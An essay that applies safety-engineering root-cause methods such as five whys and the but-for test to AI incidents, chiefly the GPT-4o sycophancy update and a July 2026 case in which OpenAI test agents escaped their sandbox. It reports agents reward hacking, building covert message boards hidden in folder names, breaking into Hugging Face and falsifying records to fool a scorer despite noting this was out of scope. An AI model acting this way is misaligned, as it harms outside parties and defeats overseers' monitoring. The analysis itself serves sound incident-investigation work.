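# Root-cause analysis of AI incidents with methods from safety engineering

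## Root causes, component faults and trained behaviour

Root-cause analysis is a family of methods for working out why an accident or failure happened and how to prevent a recurrence. Engineers developed these methods for factories, chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft. Investigators now have reason to try them on artificial intelligence, particularly on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root-cause analysis of incidents, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan observed in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one or what information to base it on. Applying these methods to AI is difficult partly because much of the older practice was developed for parts that break, while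 a language model can do harm because of how its developers trained it, even when nothing has broken.

### What investigators look for

Root-cause analysis is meant to prevent further incidents. Under an older NASA mishap rule (2017), investigators began each formal interview by reading the witness a statement that their purpose was to find the proximate and root causes of the mishap and recommend ways to prevent similar ones, not to place blame or determine legal liability. The agency also promised to keep testimony confidential as far as the law allowed, presumably because people who fear punishment leave things out.

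The relevant standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015), which engineers usually cite as IEC 62740. It excludes responsibility and liability from its scope. It divides an investigation into five steps: deciding on the need and scope, establishing the facts, analysing them, validating the result by choosing between rival explanations, and presenting it. It also distinguishes analyses that use only verifiable facts from those that produce hypotheses about causes, and warns against confusing the two. Most accounts of why a model misbehaved are hypotheses until someone tests them with an experiment.

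A small industrial accident can introduce the vocabulary. *Conduct Incident Investigations*, a test version of a worksheet from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), traces a worker's sprained ankle to a puddle of oil, then to a leaking compressor motor, a lack of regular inspections, and finally a management decision to cut the maintenance budget. Suppose the oil escaped through a cracked rubber seal.

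The proximate cause is the cause closest in time and mechanism to the harm, here the oil under the worker's shoe. A root cause is a cause whose removal should prevent the failure from recurring, not only end this instance. A new seal would stop this leak, but without inspections it too would eventually crack unnoticed, so the root cause lies in the missing inspections and the budget decision behind them. A contributing factor makes the accident more likely or worse without being necessary for it; poor lighting in the room would be one. A corrective action is a change that removes a root cause or weakens its effect, such as a funded inspection schedule. Mopping up the oil is only containment. *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (Leitner, 2019), a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, uses that term for immediate steps to stop the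 damage from spreading.

To decide whether something was a cause, investigators ask whether the failure would have happened without it. This is the but-for test, and IEC's definition of a "necessary causal factor" amounts to the same thing. On its own, the test counts too many things as causes. The worker would not have slipped if the factory had never existed, so somebody has to judge which of the necessary conditions are worth changing. The test can also miss causes. If two compressors leak onto the same spot and either leak would have been enough to make the worker slip, neither passes. IEC also recognises that removing a root cause may only change the likelihood of the event. This matters for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can end well on one run and badly on the next. Investigators then need to find out whether the failure becomes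 rarer when the suspected cause is removed.

Engineers do not agree on one definition of a root cause. The IEC defines it as a "causal factor with no predecessor that is relevant for the purpose of the analysis", so the answer depends on why someone is asking. A purchasing department that only wants to choose a better seal could stop at the rubber. Leitner defines it as the original event, action or condition that generated the problem, which gives no obvious place to stop, since the budget cut had causes too. OSHA's *The Importance of Root Cause Analysis During Incident Investigation*, a fact sheet written with the Environmental Protection Agency, defines it as an underlying, system-related reason that points to something correctable. Defining a root cause in terms of prevention has one practical advantage over searching for an origin, because investigators can check it by making the change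 and watching whether the failure returns. They still need a stop rule, a stated or unstated criterion for deciding that they have gone back far enough.

### Accidents with and without a broken part

The older model of an accident is a chain of events. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a paper on the process industry, engineers have traditionally treated safety as a problem of failure, in which one failure leads directly to the next until there is a loss. On that view, engineers prevent accidents by keeping individual parts from failing. The compressor accident fits this model well, since a seal cracks, oil leaks and a worker slips. The model's great merit is that somebody can verify each event in the chain. Its weakness is that investigators may be tempted to stop at the broken part. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of training slides, describes investigators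 who identify the failed part and the immediate cause of its failure, then stop, leaving underlying causes in place that can produce similar mishaps.

In the systems view, accidents come from interactions among parts, people and rules, and can happen even when no part has failed. A small change to the compressor example shows this. Suppose the seal is sound but leaks a few drops a day, within the manufacturer's tolerance. A tray beneath it holds a week's worth of drops. The cleaners used to empty the tray every week, but they switch to every two weeks, as their contract permits. The seal, tray and cleaners all meet their specifications, yet oil still reaches the floor. An investigator who looks for a failed part will not find one, and a new seal of the same type will not solve the problem. The 2026 paper does not deny that component failures still cause accidents. It argues that other kinds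 of cause, including managerial and organisational ones, have become more important and need different tools.

IEC describes twelve techniques in detail, four of which are especially useful for seeing what root-cause analysis can do with AI. In the five whys, investigators ask why the accident happened, then why that cause arose, and so on until they reach something that, if corrected, would prevent a repeat. For a fishbone diagram, they draw possible causes as branches off a spine that ends in the accident, and cross out those the evidence rules out. An AcciMap, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, is a chart that arranges causes by level, from physical events up through management to regulators and government, and links them with arrows. In CAST, which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed from STAMP, her systems model of accidents, investigators ask which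 controls should have kept the process safe and why they did not. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists AcciMap and CAST among the four systems methods in wide use since the turn of the century.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers in stages during training.

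In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model. At each point, the algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, careful or sloppy, because its training text contained both. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing these adjustments on a much smaller set of examples, often conversations in which an assistant answers the way the developers want.

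In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or works through a task and receives a score, called the reward. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates their preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. The algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody specifies how the model should earn the score, so any tactic that works becomes more likely, including tactics the designers would have rejected. Reward hacking means earning reward or a passing score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning during an evaluation contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. They also describe a milder version with human ratings, in which users may give good marks to answers that agree with them rather than to correct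 ones, and so encourage flattery.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer issues a new version. To deploy the model, the developer writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that accompanies each use of the product, and places the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. An agent may also work in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. A deployment cause lies in the set-up or use of a model, such as its system prompt, permissions, sandbox or task. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its maker, xAI, attributed this to a change in the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

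A training influence, by contrast, is anything in a model's data, rewards or training procedure that shifted its behaviour. Such influences produce trained dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Ezell and colleagues draw a similar line. They list training data, feedback and learning methods as training-related factors, and system prompts and the harness (which they call scaffolding) as deployment-related ones. They put the task, the tools and the available information in a further group of contextual factors. They admit that their categories can blur. For example, a reward function belongs to the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task.

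### Why a trained disposition is unlike a cracked seal

An engineer can take out a faulty seal, but a trained disposition typically builds up from many small training influences. One flattering answer with a good rating hardly changes the weights, while a hundred thousand of them may change how the model talks to everybody. Removing any single answer would leave the flattery in place, so no single answer passes the but-for test, although the whole collection does. The collection is a diffuse cause, meaning a set of training influences that together produce a behaviour, with no single faulty item. It can still be a root cause, because removing the whole set should prevent recurrence, but doing so is likely to require a different rating scheme and another round of training. Some training causes are more compact. Ezell and colleagues include poisoned data among their examples, and if an attacker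 has planted a batch of harmful documents, investigators may be able to find and delete it.

The influences also interact. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering and agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote afterwards that these changes had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". This was a hypothesis, and Ezell and colleagues cite the case to show that the cause was not obvious even to the developer. If it is right, looking for one bad change would not have explained the fault, just as looking for a failed part does not explain what happened in the story of the tray and the cleaners. The systems view is therefore useful here, although people have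 mostly applied it to organisations and machinery rather than to what happens inside a training run.

There is also no place where the defect is visible. An engineer can recognise a cracked seal because she knows what a sound one looks like, but there is no drawing of correct weights to compare a model with. Researchers can sometimes link patterns of activity inside a model to a behaviour, but that is far from finding a number out of tolerance. The training data may not reveal the defect either, since each flattering answer can pass for ordinary politeness. The IEC standard defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required" and adds in a note that this means failure of an item, not of behaviour more generally. That definition fits a flattering model poorly, because the model has not worn out or broken and works as training left it. The standard still applies to AI, since it covers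 any event that someone wants to explain and allows for causes that originate in specification or design. But an investigator who begins by asking what failed may be looking for a failed component that does not exist.

Finally, a disposition appears only in some circumstances. A model that cheats on coding tasks may do so only when the honest solution is hard and it can access the tests, and seem reliable otherwise. Physical faults can be intermittent too (some seals leak only in the cold), but an engineer can still inspect the seal between leaks. With a model, she has to recreate the circumstances and repeat the run enough times for the behaviour to appear. If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand runs, ten runs will miss it about 99 times in 100. Leitner treats any spaceflight problem that a review board cannot reproduce as a red flag, and wants the board to assess and communicate the remaining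 risk if it cannot find the root cause. The same caution seems right when a model misbehaves once and then behaves well on a second try.

Because circumstances trigger the trained disposition, the but-for test can identify two causes of the same incident. It may be true both that the model would not have cheated without that particular prompt and that it would not have cheated on that prompt if it had been trained differently. The first cause points to changing the prompt and the second to changing the training, but only changing the training also addresses the other prompts that would have had the same effect.

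### AI incidents with ordinary faults

Many AI incidents are caused by component faults rather than trained behaviour. Ezell and colleagues point out that a customer-service agent may give generic advice because a limit on the number of requests stops it from looking up the customer's orders. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the harness does not pass on all the error messages, or because the software libraries in its workspace are out of date. In each case, somebody can find the faulty line or setting, correct it and run the task again. The classical methods suit such cases, and looking for a deeper cause in the training data would waste time.

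Outsiders seldom have the evidence needed to tell the two kinds of incident apart. Ezell and colleagues ask for logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. They note that public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. Even with good records, an incident can show features of both kinds. In one they cite, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left it unusable. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, and restricting them is a sensible corrective action. Whether the permissions were the root cause depends on how the same model behaves with similar access on other machines, which the log of a single session does not show.

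## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and its documented causes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ordinary security faults and trained behaviour both contributed, which makes the incident a good case for comparing techniques. Two detailed accounts came out on August 26: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

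The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the agent got in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from an internal package store that OpenAI hosted using a product called Artifactory.

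### From notes in May to the intrusion in July

The first signs appeared during training. On May 8, according to OpenAI, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent, missing a file for its own task, left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and going online without permission.

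On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic caused the store to fail late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the store offline, and engineers rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

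By July 8, agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board. On July 10, one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Between July 11 and 13, agents used exposed credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets for users. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

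Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems in a separate incident. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own break-in. OpenAI thus connected agents to the intrusion a week after it ended, and only because agents had also attacked OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reasonably called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate.

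### Deployment causes

The causes in OpenAI's report fall into three groups: deployment, training and organisation. The deployment causes are the easiest to establish because most are settings someone can look up.

One cause was a package store login that OpenAI had given to many agents. OpenAI says the agents needed only this login to build the first message board and did not have to exploit any vulnerability. Engineers removed the shared login from new workloads on July 5 and 6, but by July 8 the agents had a new board, this time with messages hidden in folder names. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents could do this with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, because the store was not designed to keep its users from communicating. As a rough but-for test, this suggests that the shared login helped cause the May board but was not necessary for the July one, and that the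 common store was the more lasting condition. The test is rough because the agents had also changed by July, when the research model had been through training while the first board was in use.

Another deployment cause was the lack of safeguards. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The agents also lacked the system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses with customers. This is the only cause OpenAI later set out to test by experiment, and it reports that agents compromised infrastructure far less often with the production harness and system prompt.

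The tasks themselves also contributed. Despite many attempts, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of the test. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The agent that started the July board had concluded that its assigned bug could not yield the flag, and its first message asked for ideas.

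Many of the 198 tasks that nobody had solved were probably impossible, though not necessarily all of them. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that about 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If the estimate holds for OpenAI's version, at least 269 of its 898 tasks were impossible in this sense. That is more than the number left unsolved, so models must have passed some impossible tasks by other means. This could easily happen because, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's set-up checked only whether the flag was correct, not how the agent had obtained it.

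The 93% figure is a count and does not by itself show that impossible tasks caused the behaviour. Agents with easy tasks finish and leave, while agents with impossible tasks stay longer and have more time to find a message board. OpenAI reports that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. This is closer to experimental evidence because OpenAI set the budgets, although it did so to measure capability. Running the same agents with the same budgets on only solvable tasks would separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of larger budgets. In practice, both explanations point to the same problem, which is that OpenAI gave persistent agents a great deal of time to work on tasks that may have had no honest solution.

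### Training influences

Deployment causes explain why the agents had the opportunity and a reason to cheat, but not why so many of them did. To find out, OpenAI searched the agents' written reasoning from the training runs behind the research model and found that similar behaviour had earned reward in those runs.

It gives two examples. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. In the other, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a test website, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and used that control to change the time. OpenAI says that the model also received a positive reward in cases like this.

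The trends matter more than these single episodes. OpenAI reports that cheating of this general kind rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased over one of them. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing other agents data they were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI published the trends in probing and communication as charts and does not state the rates in its text, so readers can see the direction of change but not how common the behaviour became.

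These trends are also counts, and they fit more than one explanation. The model may have probed more because training rewarded probing, which is OpenAI's view, or because it was becoming more capable and so noticed more openings. The two explanations are compatible, since a tactic has to succeed before training can reinforce it. Separating them would require an ablation, in which the model is retrained without those rewards and the results are compared. OpenAI reports no such experiment.

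The explanation of the message boards' origin depends even more on judgement. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the improvised messaging generalised from this training, which had rewarded cooperation with other agents. It adds that agents sometimes used improvised channels during training even when they lacked the tool, and that training then reinforced the habit. This is plausible, but the same training could have taught the model to use only the official tool, and OpenAI does not say how it ruled out other origins.

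Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that their investigation would not cover this question, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. An OpenAI researcher suggested to them that training in collaboration could explain why agents followed one another's requests, but pursuing this was outside the agreed scope.

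If OpenAI is right, the training causes of the incident were diffuse, and correcting only the two tasks it describes would probably have changed little. OpenAI also admits that cheating is hard to distinguish from resourcefulness. Most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history, and users often want an agent to find shortcuts.

### Signals that did not reach the right people

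The organisational causes concern what people at OpenAI knew and when they knew it. The team that saw an agent on the message board in late May apparently did not trigger a wider response. The responders on June 27 knew about both the board and the network activity, and let the run continue. After the July 4 outage, engineers repaired the store without full information. According to OpenAI, this was because the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

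The engineers only fixed the flaw in the package store, and the board was back within two days. That repair makes sense to an engineer who believes that a few agents have found a flaw. An engineer who knows that agents in separate sandboxes have been trading methods for weeks has reason to expect another attempt, and to keep the evaluation closed until she understands why they do it.

The evidence here consists of dated alerts and decisions, which are firmer than anything in the section on training, but the causal claim built on them is weaker. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Whether an earlier response would have prevented the intrusion depends on what the response was. Stopping the run on June 27 and starting another the next week might only have delayed the intrusion, as the shutdown of July 5 did. OpenAI also claims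 that its new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it does not describe how it tested this.

OpenAI's account also does not explain why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue, or why the team that saw the board in May did not raise the alarm more widely. They may have lacked clear instructions, or seen so many agents misbehave in tests that one more did not stand out. These explanations call for different remedies. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its response processes, so the organisational findings are best treated as provisional.

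### What the agents were after

The two accounts disagree on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks and tried to steal them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the July message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI set the dates and questions that the investigators could cover, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them an estimated $400,000 in free use of its models for the analysis.

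The best evidence for their reading is the order of events. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right flag for any task, so they had little need to steal flags. But they concluded from a passage in the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the intended weakness. Most of the activity on the board then went into getting round this check, for instance by falsifying records of their own actions. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems largely for the same purpose, looking for records of other test runs that might show how the scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had.

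The statistics on motive are less certain than this sequence of events. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It chose the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives are hard to tell apart because an agent might want a transcript to learn about the scorer. They noticed no lies in the model's work but say they might have missed some.

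Both accounts describe reward hacking, and OpenAI also reports attempts to trick the evaluator, which narrows the disagreement. The remaining difference matters for prevention. If the agents had wanted only answers, keeping solutions off the internet would have removed their reason to attack, but it would have done little to stop agents that already had the answer and needed to disguise how they got it. The scorer account also includes a deployment cause missing from OpenAI's report. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' instructions limited them to the intended weakness and said that other approaches would fail, though Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt. Without that warning, the agents might have cheated by submitting their illegitimate flags and then stopped, perhaps without attacking anyone.

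The transcripts also show that most of the agents understood their limits. Agents often wrote that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few refrained. One acknowledged this and wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent's written reasons don't prove what caused its behaviour, but these two are among the conditions that OpenAI blames.

### Was it an outlier?

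OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", referring to the impossible tasks, the persistence of the models over long periods, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. This seems a fair description of the outcome, since hundreds of agents rarely attack a company together and OpenAI's customers use its models with safeguards that were missing here.

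One criticism of the description is that these conditions did not come together by chance. An impossible task keeps a persistent agent searching, and the search leads it to the message board, where it finds other agents' methods. Developers are also building agents to work for longer and in larger groups, so the combination should become more common. In interviews that support this criticism, several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Other companies' agents have reportedly done so too. The investigation's scope also excluded the question of whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern.

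OpenAI's own evidence suggests that the intrusion, though rare, grew out of more common behaviour. During ordinary training, with no cybersecurity test involved, the agents of May 8 and May 12 also looked for workarounds when they could not complete their tasks as intended. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the size of its training runs make it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

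## Following a single chain with five whys

Five whys is the simplest of the four techniques. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who designed Toyota's production system in the 1950s, called it the basis of the company's scientific approach. Accounts differ on who invented it. Galley's *Case-Study* credits Sakichi Toyoda, whose loom company grew into Toyota. A former Toyota trainer named Kato told the TWI Institute, a training organisation, that he had suggested the technique to Ohno.

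### How the method works

The investigator starts with a written description of one problem and, ideally, with people who have seen it happen. Toyota taught its staff to go and look at the machine instead of reasoning from a desk, so each answer should be an observation, which then becomes the subject of the next question.

*Using five whys to review a simple problem* (NHS England and NHS Improvement, 2022) gives a hospital example. A patient arrived late in the operating theatre because of a long wait for a trolley. Staff had to find a replacement because the original trolley's safety rail had worn and broken. Nobody had checked the rail regularly, and one reason may have been that the hospital had no maintenance schedule. The analysis produces this chain and a remedy for its last link, in this case a proper schedule.

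The number five is only a rule of thumb. NHS England and NHS Improvement advise a team to stop when it agrees that it has found a key reason, but Galley observes that many organisations treat the fifth answer as the root cause. A team can follow either rule and still agree on the wrong answer.

An investigator can check a finished chain by reading it from the bottom up with "therefore" between the steps. The hospital had no maintenance schedule, therefore nobody checked the rail, therefore it broke. If a step makes no sense in this direction, it probably doesn't explain the step above it. This check catches bad logic but not false facts, and it can't reveal causes the team never considered. For example, another team might have asked why no spare trolley was nearby, and recommended buying one.

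### Two chains for the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion supports at least two chains, which start from the same event and the same first answer.

| Step | Chain ending at the package store | Chain ending in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why did agents get into Hugging Face's systems? They had reached the internet, and they used login credentials and software weaknesses they found there. | The same question and answer. |
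| 2 | Why could they reach the internet? A flaw in the package store let them send requests through it. | Why did they go after Hugging Face? They were looking for a way to cheat on their tests. |
| 3 | Why could they exploit the store from a sandbox? The sandboxes had access to it so that agents could install software. | Why did they want to cheat? Many of their tasks probably had no honest solution, and the agents rarely gave up. |
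| 4 | Why was the flaw still there? Nobody at OpenAI knew about it, and the repairs of early July had closed other routes. | Why did they break out of bounds instead of failing? The research model had learned to probe its surroundings when the expected tools did not work. |
| 5 | | Why had it learned this? Some training tasks rewarded it. |

The chains separate at the second why because the first answer contains two facts, that the agents could reach Hugging Face and that they were trying to get in. The investigator can ask "why?" about either. One who asks what made the attack possible will find a security flaw, while one who asks what the agents were after will end up examining the training runs. Five whys has no rule for choosing between these questions, so in practice the choice may depend on the investigator's job. A security engineer, for example, is likely to ask about access.

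The choice of chain also determines the remedy. The package-store chain leads to patching or removing the store, and OpenAI has since removed it from the environment where its research agents work. The training chain leads to a change in what the company rewards. OpenAI plans to extend reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour to more of its training, and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a run. OpenAI is pursuing both remedies, so it evidently followed more than one chain.

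The evidence for the store chain is stronger than the evidence for the training chain. Engineers can confirm a flaw in the store by trying the exploit on a copy of the old version. The training chain, read upwards, includes the step "training rewarded probing, therefore the model probed more". This is plausible, but OpenAI has reported no ablation that would test it.

Investigators can all ask what the agents wanted and still disagree about the answer, as the two published investigations do. If the agents wanted solutions, as OpenAI holds, the next question is why they were willing to steal them, which leads fairly directly to shortcuts that had earned reward in training. If they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, as Wijk and colleagues concluded, the next question is why they thought the flags they already had weren't enough. Part of the answer is the warning in their instructions,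 which is a deployment cause. Investigators could continue this chain into training by asking why the agents preferred deceiving a scorer to failing.

The agents' actions do not always show which answer is right. On July 9, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that had started the July message board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. It contained another model's attempts at CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agent asked the board whether anyone had credentials, and the search for them began. An agent looking for either solutions or clues about the scorer would have had reason to do this. Another agent, which coordinated much of the work on the board, also hoped that Hugging Face's infrastructure might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack, so that they could replace these with easier versions. A single chain can include only one of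 the various reasons that hundreds of agents had for taking part.

Outsiders also have little evidence for checking OpenAI's answer. A critic complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the company's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. METR had asked for more than either investigation provided. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to determine whether such misbehaviour came from specific training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes.

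### The GPT-4o sycophancy failure

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a harder case for five whys because OpenAI suspected that a combination of training changes caused the flattery. OpenAI published two postmortems, or written accounts of what went wrong. The programmer Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

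OpenAI usually updates the model by making many small adjustments to its training, testing them independently and combining them into one new version. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The balance between these signals shapes the model's behaviour. The April changes to feedback, memory and data had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This seemed sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

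The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some of the experts who tested it by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the unease of a few testers and released the model.

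The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, went along with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was a rough but-for test of the update as a whole, because users got more balanced answers once the old model returned, but it could not show which of the changes mattered.

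OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2 it gave a more complicated account, saying that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The user ratings had probably made this worse by favouring agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It called all this an early assessment.

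OpenAI did not present its findings as five whys, but they fit into a chain:

1. Why did ChatGPT flatter its users? The April update had made the model favour agreeable answers.
2. Why did the update do that? Its changes together weakened the main reward signal, and user ratings probably added to the effect.
3. Why did OpenAI release the model? The test results were good and users in the trial liked it.
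4. Why did the tests miss the problem? None of them measured sycophancy.
5. Why not? OpenAI did not yet treat this kind of behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

The subject changes between the second and third steps. The second answer is about training, so the next question should be why these changes weakened the main reward signal when combined. Instead, the third question is why OpenAI released the result. The gap is clear when the chain is read from the bottom up, because "OpenAI released the model, therefore its reward signal had weakened" makes no sense. The last three steps explain how a sycophantic model reached the public, but not how it became sycophantic.

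The explanation of the release is still useful. If OpenAI tests every new version for sycophancy, as it promised, it can catch another flattering model whatever the cause. The account also suggests a weakness in the user trial that OpenAI does not spell out. The company judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings it had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well in the trial, so the good result was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

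But a test for sycophancy would not catch a different trait that emerged in the same way, and the second answer gives little idea of what to look for. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 3 points more than a flattering one under the old rewards, and that each of three changes shifts the balance by 2 points towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still wins by a point, so each change looks harmless when tested alone. With all three, it loses by 3 points. If OpenAI removed any one of them, the frank answer would still lose by a point, so no single change would pass the but-for test.

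This is a diffuse cause on a small scale. An analyst can record it in the chain only as "the changes together", and OpenAI's explanation goes no further. Answering the next "why" would require measurements of how the changes interacted, and OpenAI has published none.

### Card's case against the method

In *The problem with '5 whys'* (*BMJ Quality and Safety*, 2017), the patient-safety researcher Alan Card argues that accident investigators should abandon the technique, mainly because it follows only one of an accident's many causal paths. He imagines three teams investigating why a patient received somebody else's medication. The first asks why nobody checked the patient's wristband and ends at a badly designed label printer. The second starts by asking why the wristband was missing and ends at a hospital that does not regard such equipment as critical to safety. The third starts with two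 patients with similar names in the same room, and traces this through a shortage of nurses and a norovirus outbreak to a culture of just getting the job done.

Card's diagram of the case has 30 pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. By his count, following a chain to one or two root causes would reveal less than 3% of the opportunities for improvement. This probably overstates the loss, since the 75 are not equally important and no hospital would act on all of them. The three chains are enough to support his point without the percentage.

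The result also depends on what the people asking already know. Card thinks two teams working independently would be unlikely to produce the same chain, and he cites a warning from Minoura, one of Ohno's successors at Toyota, that people may answer without going to look. In AI incidents, investigators are probably more likely to find causes in deployment than in training. An outside investigator may know a good deal about sandboxes and system prompts but have no access to the training records, so she can't trace the chain back into training.

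The method also doesn't require anyone to test the answers. Card reports that a popular teaching example gets several facts wrong. In the example, harsh cleaning chemicals are damaging the Washington Monument. The cleaners use them on pigeon droppings, the pigeons come for spiders, the spiders come for midges, and the midges come for the evening lights. According to Card, the building was really the Lincoln Memorial, water caused the damage, not chemicals, and pigeons had nothing to do with it. The midges were real, and turning the lights on an hour later reduced their numbers by about 85%, but tourists taking photographs complained and the change was reversed. This experiment supported the last link in the chain, but people accepted the false links in the middle because the story was convincing.

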